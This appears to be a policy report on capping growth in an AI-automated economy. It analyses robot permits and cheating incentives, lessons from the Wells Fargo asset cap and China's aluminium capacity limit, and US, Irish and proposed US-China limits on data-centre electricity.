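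Permit prices might rise before they fell. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at the start of an industrial boom, and thinks more people might work in factories while it lasted. Later, the hourly wage would stop being a useful guide to a permit's value, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox report. The value would then depend on how much one more robot added to production.

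### The gain from cheating

A firm that runs a robot without a permit saves the price of the permit. If a permit costs $200,000 per robot, a factory with 1,000 illegal robots would save $200 million and recover the cost of its machines in six weeks.

Confiscation alone would be a weak deterrent. If inspectors seized an illegal robot after six weeks, the owner would have broken even, and any work it did beyond that point would be profit. The government would have to find illegal robots faster than that or impose heavy fines. If the owner had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $2 million per robot to outweigh the $200,000 saved. Lower wages would reduce the temptation, since the price of a permit would fall with them and an illegal robot would take longer to pay for itself.

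The zones simplify inspection. Inspectors can check robots inside a zone against a register, and outside the zones they only have to detect AI-enabled industry, because all of it is illegal there. Random checks could work well inside the zones. If 1% of the robots there had no permit, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors can enter any building without warning and that nobody hides illegal robots before an inspection. The register would also have to be up to date, because a fleet that quadruples in a year grows by 12% a month.

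Robots would be harder to count at the factory than chips. Alexander points out that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Binder compares a humanoid robot to a car, since both need metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Many manufacturers could therefore learn to build humanoid robots, and a firm could buy the parts and assemble its own.

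An illegal robot would also need an AI to control it. If that AI ran in a monitored data centre, inspectors could look for unregistered robots receiving instructions. A robot with its own chips would avoid this check. Chips in consumer products are a weak point of the plan in any case, because enough of them together could train a dangerous AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that under the plan, governments might need to require permits for consumer chips too, or a redesign that makes them unusable for AI training, if output of consumer hardware looks likely to reach about twice its current level.

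### What counts as one robot

The chip cap is sensibly measured in H100-equivalents, a unit of performance, so a chip that does the work of ten H100s uses up ten units of the cap. A cap on the number of robots doesn't adjust for how much work each robot can do, which gives firms a reason to choose bigger and faster machines.

Suppose a small robot costs $30,000 and does the work of one person, while a large robot costs $150,000 and does the work of three. Without permits, the small robot is cheaper per worker replaced, at $30,000 against $50,000. If each robot needs a $200,000 permit, the large one becomes cheaper, at about $117,000 per worker replaced against $230,000. If every firm switched to the large model, 80 million permits would allow as much work as 240 million small robots could do. The cap would otherwise take nine and a half months to allow that much growth. A software update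 that made every robot work 30% faster would also increase production without requiring more permits.

It is also unclear what counts as a robot. Binder expects an automated workforce of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and mobile machines of many sizes, some with tools in place of hands. A frame with 12 arms and one computer could count as one robot or as 12. The vocabulary standard ISO 8373 defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. If permits used that definition, a machine that can do only one job would not need one. If a permit cost $200,000, a firm could spend almost that much on special-purpose machinery in place of each robot and still save money.

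A cap on robots also would not cover people who work under the direction of AI. Davidson and Hadshar generously estimated that AI management could raise the output of human workers about tenfold. A factory could raise its output this way without robot permits. Whether it had to move into a zone would depend on how the law defined "AI-enabled".

Regulators could require more permits for machines that can do more work, so that a large excavator might need five, but they would need a way to measure work. Motor power is easy to check but would favour light, fast machines. Purchase price would favour firms that build their own robots and can declare whatever price they like. A standard performance test, like the fuel-economy tests for cars, would be harder to cheat, but regulators would have to repeat it after every major software update, and a manufacturer could still program its robots to work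 slowly during the test.

### How to divide the permits between countries

An international cap also needs a rule for dividing it among countries, and each simple rule favours some countries over others. Semafor's *US robot makers push to counter China in a hold* reports that Chinese factories are installing more robots than the rest of the world combined. If shares followed recent installations, China would receive more than half. If they followed population, an American cap of 80 million would imply a Chinese cap of about 330 million. An equal split between the two countries would give the United States about four times as many robots per person as China.

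The first allocation matters a great deal because a common growth rate preserves each country's share. If two countries start with 80 million and 40 million robots and both quadruple their stock every year, the larger country always has twice as many. Its lead grows from 40 million to 640 million robots in two years. A common rate prevents the runaway gap in Alexander's example, but the country that starts behind cannot catch up while the cap restricts both.

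*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects objections from several commentators. Yishan thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject a deal that made American superiority permanent. Prakash adds that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that there may then be no deal both sides would accept, but replies that agreements often look impossible until the need becomes urgent. He also notes that the scenario includes some rebalancing of robot shares.

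Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that urgency would be enough. *AI 2040* predicts that China's leaders will change their position once they understand what is at stake. Friedman argues that they could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. His argument is about AI, but it may apply even more strongly to robots, since a country that leads in manufacturing has more to lose from a cap on them.

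In the comments under Mowshowitz's article, a reply on the project's behalf puts the chance of the deal dissolving or seriously degrading before 2040 at about 50%. Firms would pay less for a lasting permit if the cap might disappear.

### Whether growth would reach the cap

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly but consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5%. If they are right, a cap of 80 million robots might never be reached.

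Tradable permits would do little harm in that case. If firms wanted fewer robots than the law allowed, the permit price and the dividend would both fall towards zero. The zones would be a greater burden, because a factory would still have to move into one and accept foreign monitors. A fourfold limit on production could also restrict humanoid robots even in an economy growing by 4% a year, because their number could quadruple several times from today's tens of thousands without much effect on GDP.

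George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, objects in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that a lack of intelligence rarely holds hardware back. He complains of suppliers who send the wrong part, three weeks of shipping from China and the three months it takes to make a chip. These examples show that production takes time, but not how fast it can multiply. Binder's formula for construction delays gives a rough answer. If every new machine took three months to start producing, fourfold growth would require machines that could otherwise double in about four months. That is the fastest doubling time Binder considers possible, even with production methods redesigned for cheap labour. Fourfold growth therefore looks out of reach as a sustained rate for the whole economy, though robots could grow that fast for a while from a low base.

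Mowshowitz also thinks the scenario is optimistic about growth, but agrees with another commentator, Shakeel Hashim, that slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. That argument is a good defence of the rules on AI research but a much weaker one of the robot cap, which exists to restrain physical growth.

The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the authors still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, and called for other plans in the same detail so that people could compare them. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has many rules for making computing power visible to governments but almost none for how those governments decide what to allow, a gap that also matters for permits.

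A robot cap would need a procedure for halting the sale of new permits after a serious accident. If either of two rival countries could halt sales everywhere, it could use an accident as an excuse to hold back the other. If both had to agree, either could keep sales going by refusing, and the number of robots would double during a six-month dispute.

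## What past caps on a firm or an industry achieved

Two caps on growth have lasted long enough to judge, though no government has capped robots. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, froze the size of the bank Wells Fargo from 2018 to 2025, and China has limited its aluminium smelting capacity since 2017. Both caps largely held, but in each case some growth moved to places the cap did not cover.

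### A bank that could not grow

Wells Fargo had pushed sales so hard that its staff opened large numbers of fake accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) found that the bank had pursued growth without adequate risk management for its size. Fed supervisors had already pointed out deficiencies that the bank had not fully corrected. The order capped the bank's total assets at their end-of-2017 level, about $1.95 trillion, until it fixed the problems in its management.

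The Fed needed no new law or rule, because Section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act already allowed it to order a bank to stop unsafe practices and correct them. Without the bank's agreement, the Fed would have had to bring charges and hold a hearing, but Wells Fargo consented and gave up its right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court. According to the Federal Reserve's announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), every director had to sign the order. The bank first had to meet the limit less than five months later, whereas a new federal rule often takes two years or more.

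The bank's size was easy to measure because it already reported its assets every quarter on a standard form. The order compared the bank's total assets, including those of its subsidiaries, with the figure for 31 December 2017. It used the average for the current and previous quarters so that a brief surge in deposits would not break the limit. In a 2020 statement published by Dodd Frank Update, the Fed described the limit as "an overall cap on the size of the firm's balance sheet". The order did not forbid any type of business, so the bank could make any loan it liked if it cut something else.

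To end the freeze, Wells Fargo had to submit two plans within 60 days. One covered how its directors would supervise senior managers, and the other how the whole firm would control its risks. The Fed had to accept both plans, the bank had to carry them out, and outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to review the results. The original deadline for that review was September 2018.

*Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020), a Bloomberg article published by InvestmentNews, reports that executives first hoped to satisfy the requirements of the Federal Reserve's 2018 order by the end of that year, but the Fed rejected the bank's first plan and was still waiting for a new one in August 2020. The Fed lifted the cap on 30 May 2025 in its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*. The 2018 order had allowed the San Francisco Reserve Bank to do this with the agreement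 of the Fed's head of supervision, but a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, promised in 2018 that the full Board would vote first. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review.

The freeze gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to fix problems that earlier warnings had not solved. It is hard to say how much of the improvement the freeze caused, because two other regulators had also ordered the bank to reform, and the bank changed its chief executive during the freeze.

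### Where the bank's growth went

Wells Fargo made room under the Federal Reserve's asset cap by giving up less profitable assets. It pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. Over the next two years, it also cut its cash holdings and expanded its reverse repos (short-term loans backed by securities), according to the same site's *How the Fed’s asset cap changed Wells Fargo*.

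Bloomberg estimated in August 2020 that the freeze had already cost Wells Fargo about $4 billion in profit. Bloomberg assumed that a bank in the middle of a scandal would otherwise have grown as fast as its competitors, which is uncertain. The deposit figures are clearer. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo* reports that the bank held $1.34 trillion of deposits in March 2025, about the same as six years earlier, while deposits grew by 56% at JPMorgan Chase and 43% at Bank of America. One analyst estimated that Wells Fargo had missed out on $540 billion.

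Much of that money presumably went to other banks. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, co-wrote a paper that put the bank's loss at 2.2% of all bank deposits. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, also on Risk.net, found that the assets of other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% during the freeze. This leakage did not defeat the Fed's purpose, which was to reform one firm, but similar leakage would defeat a government's attempt to slow the whole robot industry by freezing one manufacturer.

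The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's assets also constrained the bank more in some years than in others. At the start of the pandemic, companies rushed to borrow and the bank had to turn away some deposits. After more than five years under the cap, chief executive Charlie Scharf called it "not a material limitation" because demand for loans was weak, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

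The Federal Reserve then relaxed the limit to allow emergency lending. Congress's loan programme for small businesses became law on 27 March 2020, and 12 days later the Fed's *Amendment of Consent Order* excluded those loans from Wells Fargo's total. The bank had to give its fees from them to the Treasury or a non-profit organisation. A robot cap could include a similar rule, so that factories making medicines or flood barriers in an emergency could expand without profiting from the exemption. But the speed of the change suggests that a regulator will find it hard to maintain any cap when people urgently need the output.

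Wells Fargo grew modestly after its asset cap ended. Its assets rose by $82 billion, or about 4%, in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*, and Wells Fargo (2026) put the total at about $2.1 trillion the following March. Had the bank grown only as fast as the slowest of its large competitors, it would have reached $2.3 trillion by early 2025. There was therefore little sign of a burst of catch-up growth. The bank had to win back customers and rebuild its branch network after closing more than 1,600 branches. An automated manufacturer that had stockpiled parts and improved its designs while capped would probably recover faster.

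### China's limit on smelting capacity

China's cap covers its whole aluminium industry. Output grew from 4 million tonnes in 2004 to 43 million in 2024, about 60% of the world total (Home 2025, *As China nears peak aluminium production, what next?*, Reuters column). On average, it doubled about every six years. Many companies built smelters without approval. Mining Weekly's *Fast-growing Chinese aluminium sector attracts increased govt scrutiny* reports that official lists showed 30 million tonnes of approved annual capacity in 2016, while another 11 million tonnes lacked approval.

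The Chinese government began a crackdown on illegal aluminium capacity in 2017. In April, one prefecture in Xinjiang stopped three companies from building 2 million tonnes of new capacity, according to SMM's *Xinjing Halts 2 Million-Tonne Illegal Aluminum Capacity Construction* (2017). AL Circle's *Ministry asks Chinese aluminium firms to get replacement capacity ready* reports that the authorities closed 3 to 4 million tonnes of illegal capacity over the year. That was about a third of the unapproved total. The national limit of about 45 million tonnes is about 50% higher than the capacity approved in 2016, so some companies that built without approval probably obtained it later.

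China uses a swap rule to keep its total aluminium smelting capacity fixed. AL Circle's *China aluminium industry up for policy reshuffling in H2 2017* explains that the government approves a new smelter only if an identified old one of the same capacity closes. For example, Argus reports that the producer Wanji planned to start building a smelter in March 2026, then begin production there and demolish its old plant in December 2027.

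A company without an old smelter can buy one, so the right to smelt has become a scarce asset, much like a tradable robot permit. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, says the government encouraged companies to acquire capacity quotas through mergers, and S&P Global quotes one of its analysts as saying high quota prices make new projects in China more expensive. The industry can still move within the country. Capacity in Yunnan, a province with plentiful hydropower, grew from about 1.5 million tonnes in 2017 to more than 6 million in 2024, according to Argus' *Viewpoint*.

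### How closely output followed the limit

China's primary aluminium output reached about 45 million tonnes in 2025. Output in the first ten months of 2026 was 38.85 million tonnes, 3.5% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in the Chinese news report *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (凤凰网, 2026). The report also cites a Bloomberg forecast of more than 46 million tonnes for the full year, which would be a record and slightly above the limit.

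Output above the cap would not prove that anyone had broken the rule, because the rule limits capacity, not output. A smelter makes aluminium by passing electric current through molten material, and a stronger current produces more metal, so a plant can exceed its rated capacity without adding equipment. Reuters (2026) describes the smelters as running very hard.

The excess may also depend on which count is used. The International Aluminium Institute puts Chinese output for the same ten months at 37.7 million tonnes, according to Металлургический бюллетень's *IAI* (2026), a report in a Russian trade journal. At that pace, full-year output would be about 45.3 million tonnes, almost exactly at the limit, compared with about 46.6 million based on the official figures. The difference of about 3% is tolerable for an industry growing by 3.5% a year. If an industry doubled every year, a 3% error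 would equal only about two weeks of growth.

China's cap has therefore been fairly effective, though it was generous at first. Total capacity in 2016, approved or not, was about 41 million tonnes, so the industry had room to expand. Output did not reach 45 million tonnes until 2025. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 41 to 45 million tonnes in about seven weeks.

### Smelting moves abroad

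Chinese aluminum companies began to look abroad as room under the domestic cap ran out. *Capped at home, China extends its aluminum dominance abroad* (Home, 2026) describes them as increasingly building smelters in other countries because of the cap. At a December 2025 conference, an official of China's metals association also expected more producers to operate both at home and abroad, according to *China's aluminum producers scrambling to expand overseas capacity* (Mysteel, 2025).

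Indonesia has attracted much of this investment. It had two working smelters in 2025 and six by November 2026, according to Металлургический бюллетень's *CNGR Advanced Material закрепилась в никелевой отрасли Индонезии* (2026), which names Tsingshan and Xinfa among the Chinese investors. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) expects Indonesian smelting capacity to grow from 1 million tonnes in 2025 to 14 million in 2030, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *CREA：铝冶炼厂扩建或将导致铝土矿枯竭 并引发新一轮自备燃煤电厂建设* (2026). Capacity would double about every 16 months, and the increase of 13 million tonnes would equal 29% of China's limit.

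This is a forecast, and companies may not build everything they have planned in Indonesia. China's cap is only one reason for the boom there. In 2023 Indonesia banned exports of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, to encourage companies to process it domestically. CREA warns that many of the Indonesian projects rely on their own coal-fired power stations, a problem that China's cap was partly meant to avoid.

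Leakage was slow to appear because the limit left room for years of growth at home and a smelter takes a long time to build. A robot industry would have neither delay if its limit restricted growth immediately and its plants took only months to build. Binder's estimate allows six months for buildings, whereas Wanji's new smelter was due to take 21 months.

### Why the caps held

The two regulators worked in very different political systems, but they had four advantages in common.

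| Condition | Wells Fargo | Chinese aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| One measurable quantity | Total assets, which the bank already reported | Tonnes of smelting capacity a year |
| Few regulated parties | One banking group | Smelters that a ministry could list by name |
| A regulator already on site | Federal Reserve supervisors | Local and provincial governments |
| Something the firm could not do without | Permission to operate as a bank | Approval to build, and a large supply of electricity |

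An automated industry would have no equally good measure of size. Total assets would be a poor choice because prices would change too quickly. If robot costs kept falling by 40% a year, as in the Goldman Sachs estimate, a firm that valued its robots at current prices could own 67% more of them each year, and double the number in about 16 months, without any increase in its assets. A physical measure such as tonnes avoids this problem, but works best when every factory makes the same thing.

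Averaging over two quarters would also loosen the limit. A firm that doubled in size every year would end the six months about 18% above its average size for the period. A regulator would need monthly or even daily figures, and would have to act on them just as quickly.

Supervisors on site are useful only if they are willing to act. Local officials in China could hardly have overlooked the construction of 11 million tonnes of unapproved smelting capacity, but it went ahead anyway. The Fed had supervisors inside one bank, yet it took more than seven years to be satisfied that the bank had fixed its problems. If the number of automated plants doubled every year, the number of reviews needed would double too.

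One feature of the Fed's order would suit a fast-growing industry. The bank could not expand until it had shown that its controls worked, so slow supervision delayed growth. But a freeze as long as Wells Fargo's, which lasted seven years and four months, would be far harsher in an industry that doubled every year, because the frozen firm's competitors would each grow to about 160 times their initial size. Few firms could survive that, so the owners would have a strong reason to repair their controls quickly, and an equally strong reason to move abroad or start a new company.

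The last condition may be the easiest to meet. A bank cannot lawfully take deposits without permission, and a smelter cannot run without a great deal of power. Wood Mackenzie describes limits on energy use as the other powerful tool that China has used to restrain aluminium production. An automated factory also needs electricity, chips and software to direct its machines. A regulator could use these inputs to restrain the factory only if the factory could not produce them itself or buy them from somebody outside the regulator's reach.

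### Splitting a firm to stay under a cap

If a cap applies to each firm separately, a firm can avoid it by splitting into several. Suppose no company may own more than 1,000 robots, and a company at that limit could double its fleet every year. After one year, it could put the extra 1,000 robots in a second company. After five years, there would be 32 companies with 1,000 robots each, and the industry would have grown as fast as it would have without the cap.

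Some US banks keep their assets just below $100 billion or $250 billion, where stricter rules begin. Splitting to stay below a threshold is expensive for a bank, because a new bank needs its own approval, capital, managers and customers. An autonomous firm could split much more cheaply, because it could copy the AI that manages it and would need little more than a new legal registration.

The Fed's cap applies to consolidated assets, which include those of subsidiaries, so the bank could not evade it by moving assets into a subsidiary. The order also binds the bank's "successors and assigns", so the bank could not escape by transferring its business to a new company. Similar rules could count all robots under common ownership together, but they would miss companies that had different owners yet ran on the same AI model and cooperated as closely as divisions of one firm. To include those companies,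 the regulator would have to count robots by the AI system that controls them, and firms could respond by using several systems.

China's swap rule deals with company splits more simply because the quota is attached to smelting capacity. If a company with 1 million tonnes of capacity splits in two, the halves still have 1 million tonnes between them. But an industry-wide total does not reward good management, because a careless company can buy as much quota as a careful one.

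A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a limit for the whole industry and allowing only firms that had passed an outside review to acquire more quota. A new company would start with no quota and no record, so a firm would gain nothing by splitting. Small unregistered workshops would remain a problem, because inspectors can easily find a giant smelter but might overlook a hundred robots assembling other robots in an ordinary warehouse.

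## Limits on electricity and data-centre construction

Even a small, unregistered robot workshop needs electricity, and so do the data centres running the AI that directs its machines. A limit on electricity would affect an automated industry whatever it made and however its owners split it into companies. No country limits electricity to restrain automated industry. In 2026, New York, Texas and many local governments restricted new data centres, but mostly over concerns about electricity bills, water and land rather than about controlling AI.

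### How an energy cap limits output

An economy's output equals the energy it uses multiplied by the output it gets from each unit of energy. If energy use grows by a share *e* each year and output per unit of energy by a share *f*, then output grows by a share *g*, where

1 + g = (1 + e)(1 + f)

When the rates are small, the maximum growth rate of output, *g*, is roughly the growth rate of the energy supply, *e*, plus the growth rate of energy efficiency, *f*.

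Suppose a law limits growth in energy use to 10% a year, and output per unit of energy rises by 2% a year, roughly the global rate in better years. Since 1.10 × 1.02 = 1.122, output could grow by at most 12.2% a year and would take about six years to double. For output to double every year under the same cap, firms would have to produce 82% more per unit of energy each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fastest growth of output | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
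|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
| 2% | 12.2% | 6 years | 3.2-fold |
| 10% | 21% | 3.6 years | 6.7-fold |
| 30% | 43% | 1.9 years | 36-fold |

Heavy industry has limited room to improve its energy efficiency. An aluminium smelter uses a little more than twice the theoretical minimum of electricity per tonne, so better smelters could at most roughly double output per unit of energy. Computer chips are improving much faster and are further from their physical limits. An economy can also raise its output per unit of energy by making different things, such as more software and less steel. An energy cap therefore restrains the production of metal and machinery more reliably than it restrains AI.

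Another weakness of a cap on a country's total energy use is that automated firms could still expand by outbidding everyone else. Suppose they start with 2% of the country's electricity and double their use every year, while the cap lets total use rise by 10% a year. They could keep doubling for six years, by which time they would use 72% of the electricity, and the amount left for homes, hospitals and other businesses would have fallen by half. To avoid this, a government would need a separate cap for automated industry, with separate meters and a legal definition of which firms it covers.

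### Four ways to limit electricity

A cap on electricity use limits the total energy consumed. Most actual measures instead limit capacity, the most power a site can draw at any moment, which is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A limit on new capacity does not affect existing sites, so it slows growth only once those sites are using all of their capacity.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Example |
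|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on use | Energy used in a year | Choice of what to make with it | China's energy limits on smelters |
| Freeze on permits | New construction | Sites already running or approved | New York |
| Queue for grid connection | New demand on the public grid | Sites with their own power | Texas, Ireland |
| Negotiated limit | Gigawatts that each country may add | Better chips, countries outside the deal | Wenger's proposal for the US and China |

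A queue for grid connections can slow growth even if nobody intends it to. If a grid operator can connect only 5 GW a year, demand on the grid rises by that amount however many firms apply, and additional applications make the wait longer. Growth becomes linear instead of exponential, at least for firms that stay in the queue.

### New York's pause

New York became the first American state to pause large data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order instructs state agencies, so it did not need a vote. According to the law firm Davis Polk's guide *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state's environmental department must set aside applications to build or expand any data centre that can use 50 MW or more, about as much power as 40,000 American homes. Applications that the department had already judged complete can go ahead.

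The New York governor's press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of up to one year. The order itself lasts until an agency finishes a statewide study of data centres' effects, and that study has no hard deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026).

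The pause does not cover sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also does not cover local permits, or state permits that officials must grant to anyone who meets the conditions. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can shrink a project below 50 MW. The order counts facilities on adjoining land together, so a developer cannot avoid the pause by dividing one campus into several buildings, but two 49 MW centres in different towns would both fall outside it.

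New York acted because developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to its grid, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities as subjects of the study, but not the purpose of the AI in the data centres.

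The state also wants developers to pay more when building resumes. Its draft guidance suggests that they contribute $1 million per megawatt to local infrastructure, housing and public services. For a $2 billion, 300 MW centre proposed in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, that would be $300 million, or 15% of the cost. Such a charge might send a marginal project elsewhere, but it would hardly deter a company that expects large profits from AI.

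### The stricter bill

Six weeks before the order, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would pause state permits for one year for new centres of 20 MW or more. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Supporters had wanted three years, and *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (King, 2026) describes the single year as a compromise.

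The bill also goes further than the order by requiring large centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and its rules might affect existing sites (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). It requires an environmental report too, which the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) says is due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. The pause would therefore end at least six months before the report that should guide what comes next. The governor's order avoids this problem by making the pause last as long as the study.

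The bill had not become law by 2 December 2026. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to the governor and that environmental groups and many upstate New York residents wanted her to sign it.

### Local pauses

Cities, towns and counties have moved faster than states. By August 2026, at least one local government in most states had acted to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of these measures are temporary and give officials time to write building standards.

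Counts of local data-centre moratoriums vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, in a July report cited by S&P Global, identified 54. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found at least 76 attempts, most of them successful. The headline of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives a far higher figure. The counts may differ in whether they include proposals, bans and expired pauses.

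The rules vary just as much. Montgomery County in Maryland stopped issuing permits for 18 months for data centres that use 25 MW or more. Lysander, a town near Syracuse, chose a six-month pause after more than 350 residents came to a meeting to oppose a 300 MW project. In September, the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in Data Center Dynamics.

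A small government can find it hard to defend a pause. Hill County approved the first one in Texas in May 2026 and withdrew it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune reports. Another Texas county, Hood, rejected a pause after a state senator warned that the county had no legal authority to adopt one. A company planning an automated factory could threaten a similar lawsuit and choose to build in the county least able to defend a pause.

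### Queues in Texas and Ireland

Texas paused new data-centre connections to its grid statewide. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the grid operator and the utility regulator to audit every data centre waiting for a connection before any of them could go ahead, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The order does not affect centres already running, though a separate law allows Texas to disconnect large users in an emergency.

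Requests for new grid connections in Texas had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is about as much power as the United States uses on average, so developers will presumably never build most of these projects. The size of the queue is therefore a poor measure of industrial growth, and a limit triggered by it would tighten when developers file speculative requests.

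The pause was short. The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026).

Ireland has restricted new data centres' connections to the electricity grid. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to its Central Statistics Office. In November 2021, the energy regulator told the grid companies to favour new centres that were outside strained areas or could generate their own power. The national grid operator then effectively stopped accepting new centres around Dublin until 2028.

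Irish data centres' electricity consumption still grew by roughly 20% a year during what was meant to be a near-freeze, from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7 in 2024, when it made up 22% of the country's total. Many centres already had contracts for more power than they were using, so they could increase their consumption without applying again. In December 2025, the regulator reopened connections on the condition that new centres provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand.

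New York's pause has the same gap because it exempts existing centres and completed applications. If an industry doubled its power use every year, unused capacity equal to three times its current use would allow two more years of unrestrained growth. For an immediate effect, a regulator would have to limit the power sites actually use, including sites with contracts for more.

### A limit agreed by the United States and China

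Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposes in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres they may add, though he does not suggest a number. The limit is meant to slow AI itself, unlike the American pauses. Wenger expects the next stage of the race to be AI that improves itself, and thinks this depends so heavily on new data centres that even a crude limit would delay it considerably.

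Wenger's plan for checking compliance copies the inspection of nuclear sites. Countries would declare every data centre of a gigawatt or more. Inspectors would account for chips, as they do for uranium and plutonium, and would visit sites, sometimes at short notice. He argues that data centres are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because they are visible to satellites and give off a lot of heat. Advanced chips also pass through only a few suppliers.

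The size threshold is a weak point because twenty centres of 50 MW add up to a gigawatt, and none of them would need to be declared. Any centres missed in satellite images would have to be found through the accounts of chips.

Efficiency is a bigger problem. Suppose a country has 50 GW of data centres and may add 5 GW a year. Its electrical capacity grows by 10% in the first year, but if chips also do 30% more work per unit of electricity, its computing power grows by 43%, as in the last row of the first table. A fixed addition becomes stricter over time, since 5 GW is only 5% of the 100 GW the country would have after ten years. But a company could also move computers from serving customers to AI research without adding electrical capacity, and only a limit on how companies use computing power would prevent that.

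Wenger thinks a slowdown would benefit the AI companies too. He argues that their customers are years from making full use of existing models, but no company can cut its spending alone without falling behind. An agreement would let revenue catch up with spending. He accepts that the stock market would probably fall as a result, but prefers that to a worse fall later. This reasoning is plausible if the companies are competing mainly for customers. A government that expects a military advantage from AI would have less reason to accept such an agreement.

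### Generating power on site

A regulator cannot restrain a company by withholding a grid connection if the company generates its own electricity. Governments are encouraging companies to supply their own power. In March 2026, technology companies signed voluntary pledges with the White House to buy, bring or build the power for their data centres, as Long and Webb (2026) report in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*. New York plans to make data centres pay more for energy or supply their own, and Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage.

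These policies make sense for protecting household bills, but they are counterproductive for controlling growth because they help the industry operate without a permission that the state could refuse. Some sites will already have a lot of generating equipment. A 635 MW centre proposed near Massena, New York, would have 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute. If each produces 2 to 3 MW, as is usual for data centres, they could run the whole site, though pollution rules and fuel costs make that unattractive except in emergencies.

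The difficulty in limiting private power plants is legal, because a rule about grid connections does not apply to them. A ceiling on energy use could include them if the law required meters on their output. The plants are hard to hide, since a 50 MW centre that ran on solar panels and batteries would need roughly 200 MW of panels, covering about five square kilometres, and a gas plant needs a pipeline. The wording of these rules matters more as automation advances, because robots that build solar panels and batteries could expand an industry's energy supply along with its factories.

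### Moving elsewhere, and who else is affected

Data centres are easier to relocate than smelters because an AI model in one country can answer questions or direct machines in another, while a smelter's owner has to ship ore in and metal out. Greenberg Traurig warns that New York's order may drive investment to other states. A national pause would prevent that, but it would not stop investment from moving abroad. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who opposes such a pause, told POLITICO that it would hand AI over to China.

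Wenger's agreement answers Gottheimer's objection, since China would slow down as well. But it would let other countries build more data centres to serve their own people, and American and Chinese companies could get around its limits by renting those centres. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count capacity by who uses it as well as where it is.

Restrictions on electricity also affect people who pose no danger. New York's definition of a data centre includes data storage and the delivery of online content, so a centre that streams films faces the same pause as one that trains AI. The exemptions for medicine and research depend on a site's main use, so they do little for a hospital that rents space in a commercial centre. Builders also lose work. The president of New York's pipe trades association objected to the legislature's one-year freeze for this reason, though he did not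 oppose the rest of the bill, according to News From The States.

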